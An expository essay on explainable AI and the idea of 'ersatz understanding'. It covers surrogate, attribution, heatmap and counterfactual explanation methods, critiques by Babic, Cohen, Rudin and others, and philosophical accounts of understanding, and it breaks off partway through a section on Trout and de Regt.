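# Ersatz understanding: when explanations of AI systems only seem to make them understood

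## How are the decisions of automated systems explained?

A person has ersatz understanding of an automated system when an explanation makes them think they understand it but does not show how it reached its output. Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen introduced the term in this sense in *Science* in 2021, to criticise the explanations that developers attach to opaque medical AI. The field that produces such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) date it as an organised field to 2016. That year DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a programme to fund it, and the European Union adopted a data protection law that many scholars read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

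### A model that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and of whether they repaid. An engineer picks a type of formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program then changes the weights little by little until the formula's outputs fit the recorded outcomes well. The result is a trained model, a fixed function f that turns an applicant's data x into a score f(x). If the model in effect refuses anyone with two missed payments, it does so because of the weights that training produced, not because someone wrote that rule.

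People can read a model's weights when there are only a few. Suppose a bank's credit score starts at 40, adds a point for every £1,000 of income and subtracts 15 for every missed payment, and the bank lends at 60. An applicant with £30,000 of income and one missed payment scores 55. People can see why the bank refused, and that another £5,000 of income would have been enough. Models whose rules are simple enough for a person to follow, such as this one or a short decision tree, are called interpretable.

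In a neural network, by contrast, each input feeds many small units, whose outputs feed further units, so a single weight means nothing by itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, built a network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and even this small network had 941 weights. Its makers can print out every weight and still be unable to state the rule the network follows. Such a model is called a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret, but publishing a secret model would not make it any less complex.

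The bank can therefore use an interpretable model, or use a black box and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. Rudin reports that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on tables of meaningful facts, such as loan files. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 factors, but three rules about age and past crimes match its accuracy. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, also prefer interpretable models and regard post hoc explanations as misleading, but they accept that in some cases, including some medical ones, the most accurate model cannot be interpretable.

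### LIME: fitting a simple model near one case

The best-known way to explain a black box is to imitate it. A surrogate model is a simple model that someone fits to the black box's outputs and offers as an explanation of it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which fits a surrogate around a single case. For one refused applicant x it works like this:

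1. Describe the case in on/off terms that a person can read. For a text these are the words present, and for an image they are patches. For a loan file, "on" could mean the applicant's own value and "off" a typical applicant's value.
2. Make up several thousand neighbours of the case by switching off components at random.
3. Run the black box on every neighbour z and record its score f(z).
4. Give each neighbour a weight πₓ(z) that shrinks with its distance from x. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how fast the weight fades.
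5. Fit a weighted sum g of at most K components to the recorded scores, with near neighbours counting most.

In symbols, LIME picks the g, out of a family G of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures the mismatch between g and the black box, here as the squared difference between their outputs, summed over the neighbours with weights πₓ. Ω measures the complexity of g. In the version above, it is zero for up to K components and infinite beyond that, so no explanation can have more than K components. The user receives a short list of components with positive or negative signs. In the original paper's medical illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

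Somebody must choose G, the on/off description, the way of making neighbours, D, σ and K before the minimisation can be solved, and the formula doesn't determine those choices. For example, the bank's black box might ignore income below £25,000 and reward it steeply above that. If the neighbours vary income in pounds, then for an applicant on £20,000, a small σ gives a surrogate in which income has no effect, and a large σ gives one in which it matters a great deal. Both surrogates are correct solutions to the minimisation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe LIME's settings as heuristic. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also identifies random sampling as a source of uncertainty, since a second run draws different neighbours.

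LIME can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models that used at most ten features per case, so that the right answer was known, and it recovered over 90% of those features. They also deliberately trained a flawed image classifier, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 suggested snow as the cue. After they saw the patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Both tests were fairly easy, because the models in the first were simple enough to need no surrogate and the classifier in the second had a single, obvious flaw.

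### SHAP: dividing up a score

Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, is a form of feature attribution: it splits one output into a contribution from each input. It starts from a base value φ₀, the model's average output, and assigns each feature i an amount φᵢ so that

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Suppose the average score is 60 and a refused applicant scores 30. Adding the applicant's income first lowers the expected score from 60 to 50, and then adding the missed payments lowers it to 30. In the other order, the missed payments lower it from 60 to 55, and income lowers it to 30. Income therefore lowers the score by 10 points in one order and 25 in the other. SHAP averages over all the orders, which gives −17.5 for income and −12.5 for missed payments. These add up to −30, the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

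Lloyd Shapley proposed this averaging in game theory as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only additive split with three properties: the contributions sum exactly to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature has more effect. This is an advantage over LIME, whose default settings can violate the first or third property.

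The contributions are unique only for a given way of handling missing values. Most models cannot run with income left blank, so "not knowing" a feature means averaging over the values it might have had. The usual shortcut treats features as independent of each other, but incomes and mortgages tend to rise together. The average therefore includes people with tiny incomes and enormous mortgages, for whom the model's scores may be meaningless. Handling the missing values differently gives different contributions.

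### Heatmaps: computing on the model itself

LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP both fit a second model, using similar weighted regressions. Other methods use the black box's own weights. The simplest is the gradient heatmap, or saliency map, for systems that classify images, such as X-rays. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculate how much the score for a class, say "fracture", would change with a tiny change in each pixel. One backward pass through the network gives all these rates of change, and the map highlights the pixels where they are largest. Raw maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, as described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), works on a late layer of the network instead. It weights each channel by its average gradient, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part as a coarse, smoother map.

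A heatmap shows the user where changes to the image would most affect the score. Rudin objects that it leaves out what the network does with that region. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

An explanation method that runs on the real network may still produce results unconnected to what the network computes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, which destroys what the network learned from its data, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular variant with crisper pictures, did not. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency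 Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task, since guided backpropagation also passed when tested on purpose-built images with several objects in each. Passing or failing on one set of images therefore does not establish whether a method is reliable in general.

### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

Wachter and colleagues proposed leaving the inside of the model alone. Their example is a person whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a statement, a program holds the model's weights fixed and searches for a changed application x′ that minimises

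λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score the applicant needs and d measures how far x′ is from the real application. The program raises λ until the new score is close enough to y′.

If the search for a counterfactual succeeds, the result is true of the model, and anyone with access can check it by submitting the changed application and watching it pass. But it is only one fact among many, and the choice of distance measure d decides which one the applicant hears. In the law school example, Wachter and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would bring a slightly above-average student down to an average predicted grade. With plain squared distance, the program cut the student's earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the entrance exam score. When they rescaled each feature by its spread, it lowered the grade average only to 3.0 and cut the exam score from 39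 to 34. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part.

### Language models that explain themselves

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write their own explanations. If the bank's staff ask a chatbot why it advised against a loan, it will produce a fluent paragraph of reasons. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call this a self-explanation and argue that it comes from the same process as the answer, without access to the internal computation behind that answer. Many models also produce step-by-step reasoning text before the final answer. This text feeds into the answer, so unlike LIME's list, it is not an after-the-fact account. Users rarely see the original reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes it as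 internal, and according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, customers get at most a summary by a different model. Researchers have tested how far self-explanations and reasoning text reveal what produced an answer, with mixed results. Among the favourable findings, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations help to predict a model's behaviour.

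### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what produced the output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. A refused loan applicant who reads "low income, two missed payments" will probably find this convincing, whatever the model did. If the model relied on the applicant's postcode, the faithful explanation would be "postcode", even though it looks odd.

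Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's answer when they saw highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

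A surrogate can also match its black box's outputs while using different features, so agreement between the two is weak evidence of how the black box works. Rudin's example is again COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never uses it. A surrogate that was faithful in every respect would be identical to the black box, and so just as hard to understand.

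Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Each test rests on assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, since conclusions vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever pass every test, and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, kind of case and use. That seems right, but how faithful an explanation must be then depends on who is asking.

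### Who wants an explanation, and what for

The bank's developers want to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. A list of influential features exposes an error like that at once, and a rough list is enough because the developers can check it against the data.

A loan officer, like a doctor with a diagnostic tool, has to decide whether to follow a particular output. The explanation must therefore be faithful in that case, but the officer has little time and usually no way to check it. Expertise in the subject helps somewhat. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a flawed explanation may persuade a layperson with its technical vocabulary, while a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning.

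Wachter and colleagues list three aims of an explanation for the person affected by a decision: to understand it, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change next time. A counterfactual explanation serves the last aim best. It is much less help to someone who suspects that the bank used a fact it should not have used.

Regulators want to know whether the model breaks the law, for instance by discriminating, and who is liable if it does. An explanation of one refusal is poorly suited to finding this out. Wachter and colleagues think that statistical analysis of many decisions is more likely to uncover systematic bias than any explanation of a single one.

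## What is ersatz understanding, and what is the argument for it?

By 2021 many academics, governments and civil society groups agreed that AI systems should be explainable, and lawmakers were moving towards requiring this. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) disputed this near-consensus, arguing that, at least in medicine, explaining black boxes has smaller benefits and greater drawbacks than its supporters claim. Ersatz understanding is their first objection.

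"Ersatz" is German for a substitute, usually an inferior one. Babic and colleagues argue that after-the-fact rationalisations of a black box probably give people a false impression that they understand it better. They call this impression "ersatz understanding" and the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold". The argument is about the understanding of people, such as doctors or patients, and does not depend on whether the machine itself understands anything.

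A bad explanation gives someone ersatz understanding only if it makes them think they understand the system. A doctor who looks at a bad heatmap and concludes that she still has no idea how the system works does not have ersatz understanding.

### The argument in four steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation comes from a second model, which is separate from the black box and only approximates it.
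2. The reasons it gives therefore need not be the ones that produced the output.
3. So it does not reveal the black box's inner workings.
4. The user nevertheless comes away believing that they understand the black box better.

Babic and colleagues base the first step on how these explanations are made. Developers fit the second model to the black box's predictions, not to the original patient data, and keep using the black box for predictions because it is usually more accurate. With an interpretable model, the same function gives both the prediction and the explanation, and people can inspect it before anyone uses it. Nobody can give a similar guarantee in advance for post hoc explanations.

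Babic and Cohen offer an analogy for the second step. A prisoner who has been refused parole asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk sees in that morning's decisions that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, which this prisoner had not, so he gives the missing diploma as the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk has no idea whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, an explanation based on T-shirts would have fitted the decisions just as well, and the clerk would have rejected it only because he knows something about judges. A program that fits surrogates has no such background knowledge.

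The analogy makes LIME look slightly worse than it is, though. The clerk sees only one morning's decisions, whereas LIME runs the black box on thousands of altered cases. That is more like asking the judge to decide the same case again with a different T-shirt. If T-shirts don't affect the model's output, LIME will give them a weight close to zero. The clerk is more like a surrogate model fitted to existing records, such as ProPublica's model of COMPAS.

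There is also a gap between the second and third steps. If the stated reasons need not be the real ones, users cannot take them on trust, but the reasons may still be correct. Babic and colleagues accordingly conclude only that post hoc rationalisations are *unlikely* to help people understand a system's inner workings. How likely an explanation is to help depends on how faithful it is.

### The law school example

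Babic and Cohen's main example is an imaginary law school that admits students based only on their undergraduate grade average (out of 4.0) and their score on the LSAT, the US law school entrance test (out of 180). They invented 150 applicants. The "admissible" ones average 168 on the LSAT and 3.7 in grades, and the "inadmissible" ones average 162 and 3.3. Scores vary randomly within each group, so the groups overlap.

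The school first tries a linear model, which draws a straight line across a chart of LSAT scores and grades and admits everyone on or above it. The model makes 9 mistakes, admitting 8 inadmissible applicants and rejecting 1 admissible one. A small neural network draws a curve instead and makes 6 mistakes, admitting 4 inadmissible applicants and rejecting 2 admissible ones.

Rejected applicants can use the linear model to work out exactly which combinations of score and grades would get them in. They can't do this with the network, because the value of an extra LSAT point depends on where they are on the curve. So the school uses the network to make decisions, fits a straight line to its curve, and gives applicants the line as an explanation.

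The line and the curve almost coincide near the average applicant, who has an LSAT score of about 165 and a grade average of about 3.6, but they separate further out. For an applicant with an LSAT score of 175, the required grade average is about 3.0 according to the line but about 3.4 according to the network. If she relies on the line, she might spend a year raising her grades from 2.9 to 3.2, reapply, and be rejected again.

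The line also misleads her about what to work on. If the line and the curve meet at an LSAT score of about 165 and a grade average of about 3.6, ten more LSAT points lower the required grade average by 0.6 according to the line, but only by 0.2 according to the network. An applicant choosing between another LSAT course and better grades will therefore think the course is worth about three times as much as it is.

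Babic and Cohen then consider a rejected applicant with an LSAT score of 170. The first line would have admitted her, so it cannot explain her rejection. They draw a second line that also approximates the curve and puts her on the rejected side. But this second line would admit some applicants with lower LSAT scores and higher grades, whom both the first line and the network reject. If one of these applicants gets the first line as an explanation, the woman with the 170 gets the second, and they compare letters, each will find that the other's rule would have admitted her.

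### What if every applicant gets her own line?

Ribeiro and colleagues only promise that LIME is accurate near the case it explains. The mistaken 3.0 comes from applying a line fitted around a score of 165 to an applicant with a 175. Used properly, LIME would fit a new line around her own scores, and if the curve is fairly smooth there, that line would put the requirement close to 3.4.

Babic and Cohen raise this objection themselves and think it makes matters worse. If every applicant gets a different line, they say, the school can no longer even pretend to be describing the boundary it applied. They compare the school to a woman who turns a man down, saying she doesn't date anyone under six feet, but a month later is seriously dating a man who is 5′8″.

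This answer is only partly right. One counterexample refutes a general rule such as "I don't date men under six feet", but a LIME line describes a model only near one input. Two LIME lines with different slopes can therefore both be right, just as two tangents to the same curve can have different slopes and each be right at the point where it touches.

A rejected applicant still wants to know what to change, but any substantial change, such as ten more LSAT points, takes her out of the neighbourhood where the line is accurate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that approximate explanations can still improve people's functional understanding of a system, but concedes that reasons other than the real ones cannot reliably guide action.

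The school could at least tell the applicant how well the line fits the neighbouring cases, which Ribeiro and colleagues point out can be estimated and shown to the user. They also accept that if the model bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. An applicant who received only the formula might well mistake it for the school's admission rule, but she would have no reason to if she also knew how well the line fitted and over what range.

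### Several explanations of one decision

Babic and Cohen add that a single applicant can get more than one explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this within a single method. SHAP's contributions are unique once someone has decided how to fill in missing features, but calculating them exactly involves 2^(d−1) combinations of the other features for each of d features, or 32,768 combinations per feature when there are 16 features. The general-purpose software therefore works from samples, and commonly fills in missing features from about 100 past records.

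Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on the same decision, a credit model's high-confidence refusal of a loan applicant. The first run ranked loan size, existing credit lines and loan length as the top three factors. The second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. They found that the rankings often changed between runs across four datasets and several types of model. The usual measure of distance between two explanations could be small even when the top factors had changed, which matters because most people read these explanations as ranked lists.

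Some of this instability is sampling noise, which a bank can reduce by using more computation. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations became more stable as the sample of past records grew from 100 to 1,000. In one of their own set-ups, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. That is less than ten seconds per case, so a bank explaining a single refusal could easily do dozens of runs.

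But a stable explanation can still be inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the past records as a few clusters made SHAP more consistent from run to run, though the results were sometimes far from those based on all the records.

Having several explanations is not always a fault. If an applicant could have got the loan with either a higher income or fewer missed payments, both counterfactuals are true. But someone who sees only one explanation may wrongly assume that it is the only one.

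### Explanations computed on the model itself

The first step of the argument is false for gradient heatmaps and counterfactuals, which developers get from the black box without a second model. Babic and colleagues mention both methods, but their argument is about the ordinary case, where a simpler model mimics the black box. Babic and Cohen explicitly limit their argument to LIME and similar algorithms.

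A mathematical result gives some support to the third step for these methods too. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who knows a model's output for one case and that the model belongs to some family of functions. An explanation lets her rule out every function in the family that would have produced a different explanation for that case. Günther, Szabados and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining functions are less complex as a group than those that were possible before she saw it. Complexity here means, roughly, how well the group can fit random labels.

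They prove that gradients and counterfactuals are not informative in this sense if the user knows only that the function is differentiable, meaning it has no jumps or corners. SHAP values are not informative if she knows only that the model is some kind of decision tree. A gradient, for example, gives the slope at one point, but a differentiable function can take almost any shape a short distance away. A loan applicant with an income of £30,000 might correctly learn that her score is rising by one point for every £1,000 of income, even though it stops rising at £30,100.

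The explanations become informative if the developer also guarantees something about the model, for example that its slopes and curvature are small or that the tree is shallow. A guarantee that the same explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant can also be enough.

Günther and colleagues conclude that without such guarantees, people learn nothing tangible about a black box from explanations of single cases. That seems too strong for real models. The proofs allow for the most erratic function in the family, and a trained credit model is probably much smoother. An applicant who receives a true counterfactual has also learned something she can act on. But to generalise from her own case, she needs to know how smooth the model is, and usually nobody has told her. Even a true explanation can therefore produce ersatz understanding, if she is right about one point but thinks she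 knows the rule.

### Must a simplified explanation be wrong?

Rudin had earlier argued more broadly that explanations of black boxes *must* be wrong, since a perfect one would be identical to the black box and could replace it. An explanation simpler than the black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. Babic and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that the second model cannot be a perfect copy.

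Rudin's argument proves that a simple explanation of a complex model is incomplete, but not that everything in the explanation is false. For example, "The bank would have approved this loan if you had earned £5,000 more" may be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the bank's model.

She also argues that if an explanation model agrees with the black box only 90% of the time, users can't trust any of its explanations, because 10% are wrong and users don't know which. This also goes too far as a general claim, since people reasonably rely on evidence that is right nine times out of ten. The argument is stronger when the errors are concentrated in one group, because a high overall rate of agreement doesn't help that group. The first line in the law school example is almost perfect for average applicants, but it is wrong for everyone with an LSAT score of 175 and a grade average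 between 3.0 and 3.4.

Rudin suggests calling these approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". People might then be less likely to misread them, though the approximations would be no more accurate.

### Do users really think they understand?

The last step is a psychological claim. Babic and colleagues think users are probably left with a false impression of understanding. They cite no experiment that measured one, but they give reasons to expect it. People tend to combine and reframe explanations into misleading stories, and a deceptively simple rationale can make them overconfident. Many people also reason badly about probabilities or defer too much to automated systems. As evidence that medicine is vulnerable to good stories, Babic and colleagues point to practices that doctors adopted and later found to be useless or harmful.

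These reasons make the claim plausible, but explanations can also have the opposite effect. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) imagine a credit officer who receives SHAP values for 20 features, cannot make sense of them, and ignores a model that would have improved his lending. He does not think he understands the model. Babic and colleagues themselves expect doctors to question a system if changing a few pixels of an image completely changes its explanation. But a doctor has to see both explanations to notice this, and a patient or loan applicant will usually see only one.

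To test the claim, researchers would need to ask people to rate their understanding of a system and predict what it does, both before and after an explanation. If their ratings rise but their predictions do not improve, the explanation has probably given them ersatz understanding.

### The limits of the argument

Babic and colleagues think post hoc explanations may still be helpful to researchers, who can approximate a black box in many different ways to generate hypotheses they can test. This exception makes sense because a researcher who suspects that a model relies on the patient's age can change the age and see what happens. If the explanation was misleading, she has lost only a little time. A doctor treating a patient usually cannot run such a test.

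Babic and colleagues argue against regulators requiring an explanation before a company may sell a medical AI device, and would rather regulators put more emphasis on clinical trials. They focus on health care for several reasons. Medical models often work on images or genetic data with huge numbers of inputs, where requiring a model that people can explain is especially likely to reduce accuracy. Mistakes in health care can also do more harm than in many other sectors. And medicine already has ways to show that something works without explaining how. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, and prescribe it because they trust the regulator and other experts who examined it. Babic and colleagues say the argument may apply to other fields to the extent that they share these features.

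They think that understanding is sometimes necessary even in medicine. For a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat, they think accuracy matters more than understanding. But for a system that decides which patients get access to a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are entitled to know the rules of a fair procedure.

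### The 2026 restatement

Evgeniou, who co-wrote the 2021 article, also co-wrote *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* with Martens and 15 others. The paper extends the warning well beyond medicine, with examples from credit scoring, criminal courts and fraud detection. Martens and colleagues describe an "illusion of understanding", in which users believe they grasp a model's logic even though it is too complex for them. They add that hindsight can make this worse, because people who have just read an explanation may wrongly think they could have predicted the output. They cite psychological research in support of the illusion, which the 2021 article does not.

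Martens and colleagues are also less hostile to explanations, which they say "can be vital". The main problem raised in 2021 was that the explanations were post hoc approximations. They treat unfaithfulness as only one of seven possible faults, including instability and irrelevance, and point out that users can misunderstand even an accurate explanation if it is too complicated for them.

Babic and Cohen regard it as a sign of insincerity when one decision has several explanations. Martens and colleagues accept that several explanations may all be reasonable, but worry about who gets to choose between them. In one of their examples, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for much less money. The bank deliberately leaves out another true explanation, that she would have got the loan if she were a man.

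Their account of a good explanation is less convincing. They define it as one that fits well with the recipient's mental model, the picture of the matter that the person already has. But they also warn about a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation matches her mental model, even though the AI system doesn't. Their definition would count that explanation as good. To exclude it, they would also have to require that an explanation be faithful to the system.

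Martens and colleagues leave open how common these problems are, and call for studies of how often each one occurs and how much harm it does.

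## How does understanding differ from the feeling of it?

Calling someone's impression of understanding false requires some idea of what real understanding is. Philosophers of science long avoided that question, partly because they thought of understanding as a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites Carl Hempel, a central figure in the twentieth-century theory of explanation, who observed that an answer can satisfy the person who asked and still be inadequate for science. Many recent accounts focus instead on what a person who understands something can do.

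### Understanding as an ability

On one common view, to understand something is to grasp what depends on what. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and work out how changing one part will affect the others. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, argues that understanding is therefore an ability, not an experience. People show it by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it, which means answering questions of the form "what if things had been different?". The more of these questions someone can answer, and the more varied they are, the better she understands.

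The simple credit score described earlier starts at 40 points, adds one for every £1,000 of income and subtracts 15 for every missed payment, and an applicant needs 60 to get a loan. Two loan officers both know that the bank refused an applicant because of "a low income and a missed payment", which is true, but only one of them knows the scoring rule. If the applicant asks what would have happened without the missed payment, she can answer that the score would have been 70 instead of 55, while her colleague can only repeat the reason for the refusal. She can also work out that a customer who earns £50,000 and has missed two payments will just get the loan.

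The philosopher Alison Hills makes a similar point with an example about charity. Someone might believe a friend who tells her that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how the second claim supports the first. According to Hills, a person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, restate the explanation in her own words and draw conclusions about similar cases.

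Philosophers disagree about whether these abilities make understanding different in kind from ordinary knowledge. Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, argues that they don't, because ordinary knowledge requires the same kind of abilities. For example, I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have noticed had it been green. This dispute makes little difference to ersatz understanding, because Sullivan agrees that people who understand why something happens can construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions. Researchers can therefore test for understanding by asking people to do these things.

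Researchers in explainable AI have sorted the abilities that matter for AI systems into six groups. In the case of the bank they would be roughly:

- **Recognising** what an output is, for instance that 55 is a credit score and falls below the pass mark.
- **Assessing** whether an output is reasonable.
- **Predicting** what the system will do with a given application.
- **Intervening**, which means finding a change to the application, or to the system itself, that brings about a chosen result.
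- **Explaining** an output by its causes, or the system by its parts and how they interact.
- **Designing** such a system part by part. Training a black box does not count, because the engineer never specifies how it works.

The later abilities tend to be harder to acquire, but a person can have a harder one without having an easier one. A programmer may be able to explain how a medical model reached its output without knowing enough medicine to assess that output. The ability a person needs depends on her purpose. A loan applicant who suspects discrimination has to assess the decision, whereas one who wants a loan next year needs to know how to intervene.

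People can appear to have these abilities by parroting an explanation or making a lucky guess. Parroting is not really explaining, and a tester can detect it by asking people to explain in other words or to predict a range of new cases. Asking people how well they understand is not a good substitute for these tests, because their answers may only reflect how they feel.

### Functional understanding and inner workings

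Most computer users know nothing about a computer's inner workings, but Ylikoski points out that they still understand something about it. They know what will happen if they rename a file or close a window without saving. This is functional understanding, the ability to say how a system's outputs would change with its inputs, without knowing what happens in between.

Someone can also have functional understanding of a black box. In the earlier example, income has no effect on the model's output below £25,000 but counts steeply in the applicant's favour above that. A loan officer who knows this, and similar facts about the other inputs, can answer most what-if questions without seeing any of the model's weights.

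An engineer who knows why a machine behaves as it does can also repair it when it fails, and can often predict what it will do in conditions nobody has tried. The loan officer knows only the pattern, which may no longer hold if the bank retrains the model or starts lending to a new kind of customer, and she might not notice for months.

Functional understanding comes in degrees, so one explanation can give someone a little real understanding and a lot of ersatz understanding. An applicant who earns £20,000 and learns that income had no effect on her score can correctly infer that a £2,000 raise would not have helped, but she might wrongly infer the same about a £10,000 raise.

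### Understanding the explanation instead of the system

The philosopher John Greco distinguishes what a person understands from the vehicle, the representation through which she understands it. A driver learns how much petrol is in the tank by looking at the fuel gauge. A surrogate model or a heatmap is likewise a vehicle through which the user wants to understand the black box.

Ylikoski thinks scientists sometimes mistake understanding a theory for understanding the phenomenon it is about, perhaps because learning a mathematical theory takes so much work. But people can understand a false theory perfectly well. Drawing the right inferences from a theory shows that they understand it, but to show that they understand the phenomenon, they have to make correct predictions about it or intervene in it successfully.

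This describes well what happens to the law school applicant in Babic and Cohen's example. She understands the straight line completely and can answer any question about it, so her feeling of understanding is accurate about the line. But she mistakes the line for the school's admission rule, which is the network's curve. Studying the line more carefully would not help her discover her mistake.

An explanation can match the black box by luck, and philosophers disagree about whether people can gain understanding in similar cases. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone who reads a history book full of errors, but whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. He thinks this reader could come to understand the period. Others, including Duncan Pritchard, reply that nobody can acquire understanding by that much luck. An applicant with a luckily accurate explanation would pass the what-if test,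 so on an ability account it is natural to say that she understands. But she cannot tell her explanation apart from an inaccurate one, so she would have been just as confident if it had been wrong.

### What the feeling is good for, and why it misleads

The feeling of understanding is the experience of something making sense. Ylikoski, following the psychologist Frank Keil, thinks it has several uses. It gives people the confidence to try things, and the pleasure of it motivates them to learn. It also helps them decide when to stop looking for more information, since nobody has time to understand everything completely. The feeling can be useful in these ways even if it is unreliable. People sometimes understand less than they think they do, and sometimes more.

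In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that the feeling of understanding is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good explanation. People have had the feeling about explanations that were badly wrong. Galen presumably had it when he diagnosed melancholy as an excess of black bile, and Ptolemy was sure that the earth lay at the centre of the universe. An accurate explanation can also fail to produce the feeling. Trout also points out that people learn a great deal without any sense of insight. In experiments on voices, participants who thought they were only learning words later identified those words faster and more accurately when the original speakers said them.

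Trout traces the feeling of understanding partly to two biases, one of which is hindsight. Before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. Three to six months after the trip, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering the outcomes as more predictable than they had found them at the time. Someone explaining an event also knows how it turned out. Many stories could connect the same facts to the outcome, and whichever one she chooses will make the outcome look inevitable.

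The other bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 experiment, people chose the more frequent of two causes of death in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1 (99% certainty), they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

These experiments are weaker evidence for Trout's claim than they look, because neither asked anyone to judge an explanation. Ylikoski makes this criticism of the argument from overconfidence, and adds that critics have disputed whether people are overconfident in general. He thinks Keil's experiments are better evidence, since they found that people overrate how well they can explain things but judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories fairly accurately.

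Keil calls this the illusion of depth of understanding, and suggests four possible causes of it. All of them could plausibly apply to someone reading an explanation of an AI system:

- People confuse what they can work out from something in front of them with what they know. A user may feel she understands a model while its heatmap is on the screen, and be unable to reconstruct anything once it is gone.
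- Insight at one level feels like insight at the levels below. Someone who learns that the brakes stop a car may feel that she knows how brakes work. Similarly, a user who learns that income lowered a score may feel that she knows how the network uses income.
- People rarely know what a complete explanation would look like, so it is hard for them to notice that theirs is incomplete.
- People seldom have to give explanations themselves, so they get little feedback on how well they can do it.

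### Trout and de Regt

Trout concludes that an explanation is good because it is accurate, and that the feeling of understanding has nothing to do with it. In his view, an accurate but opaque explanation is better than an inaccurate one that makes people feel they understand.

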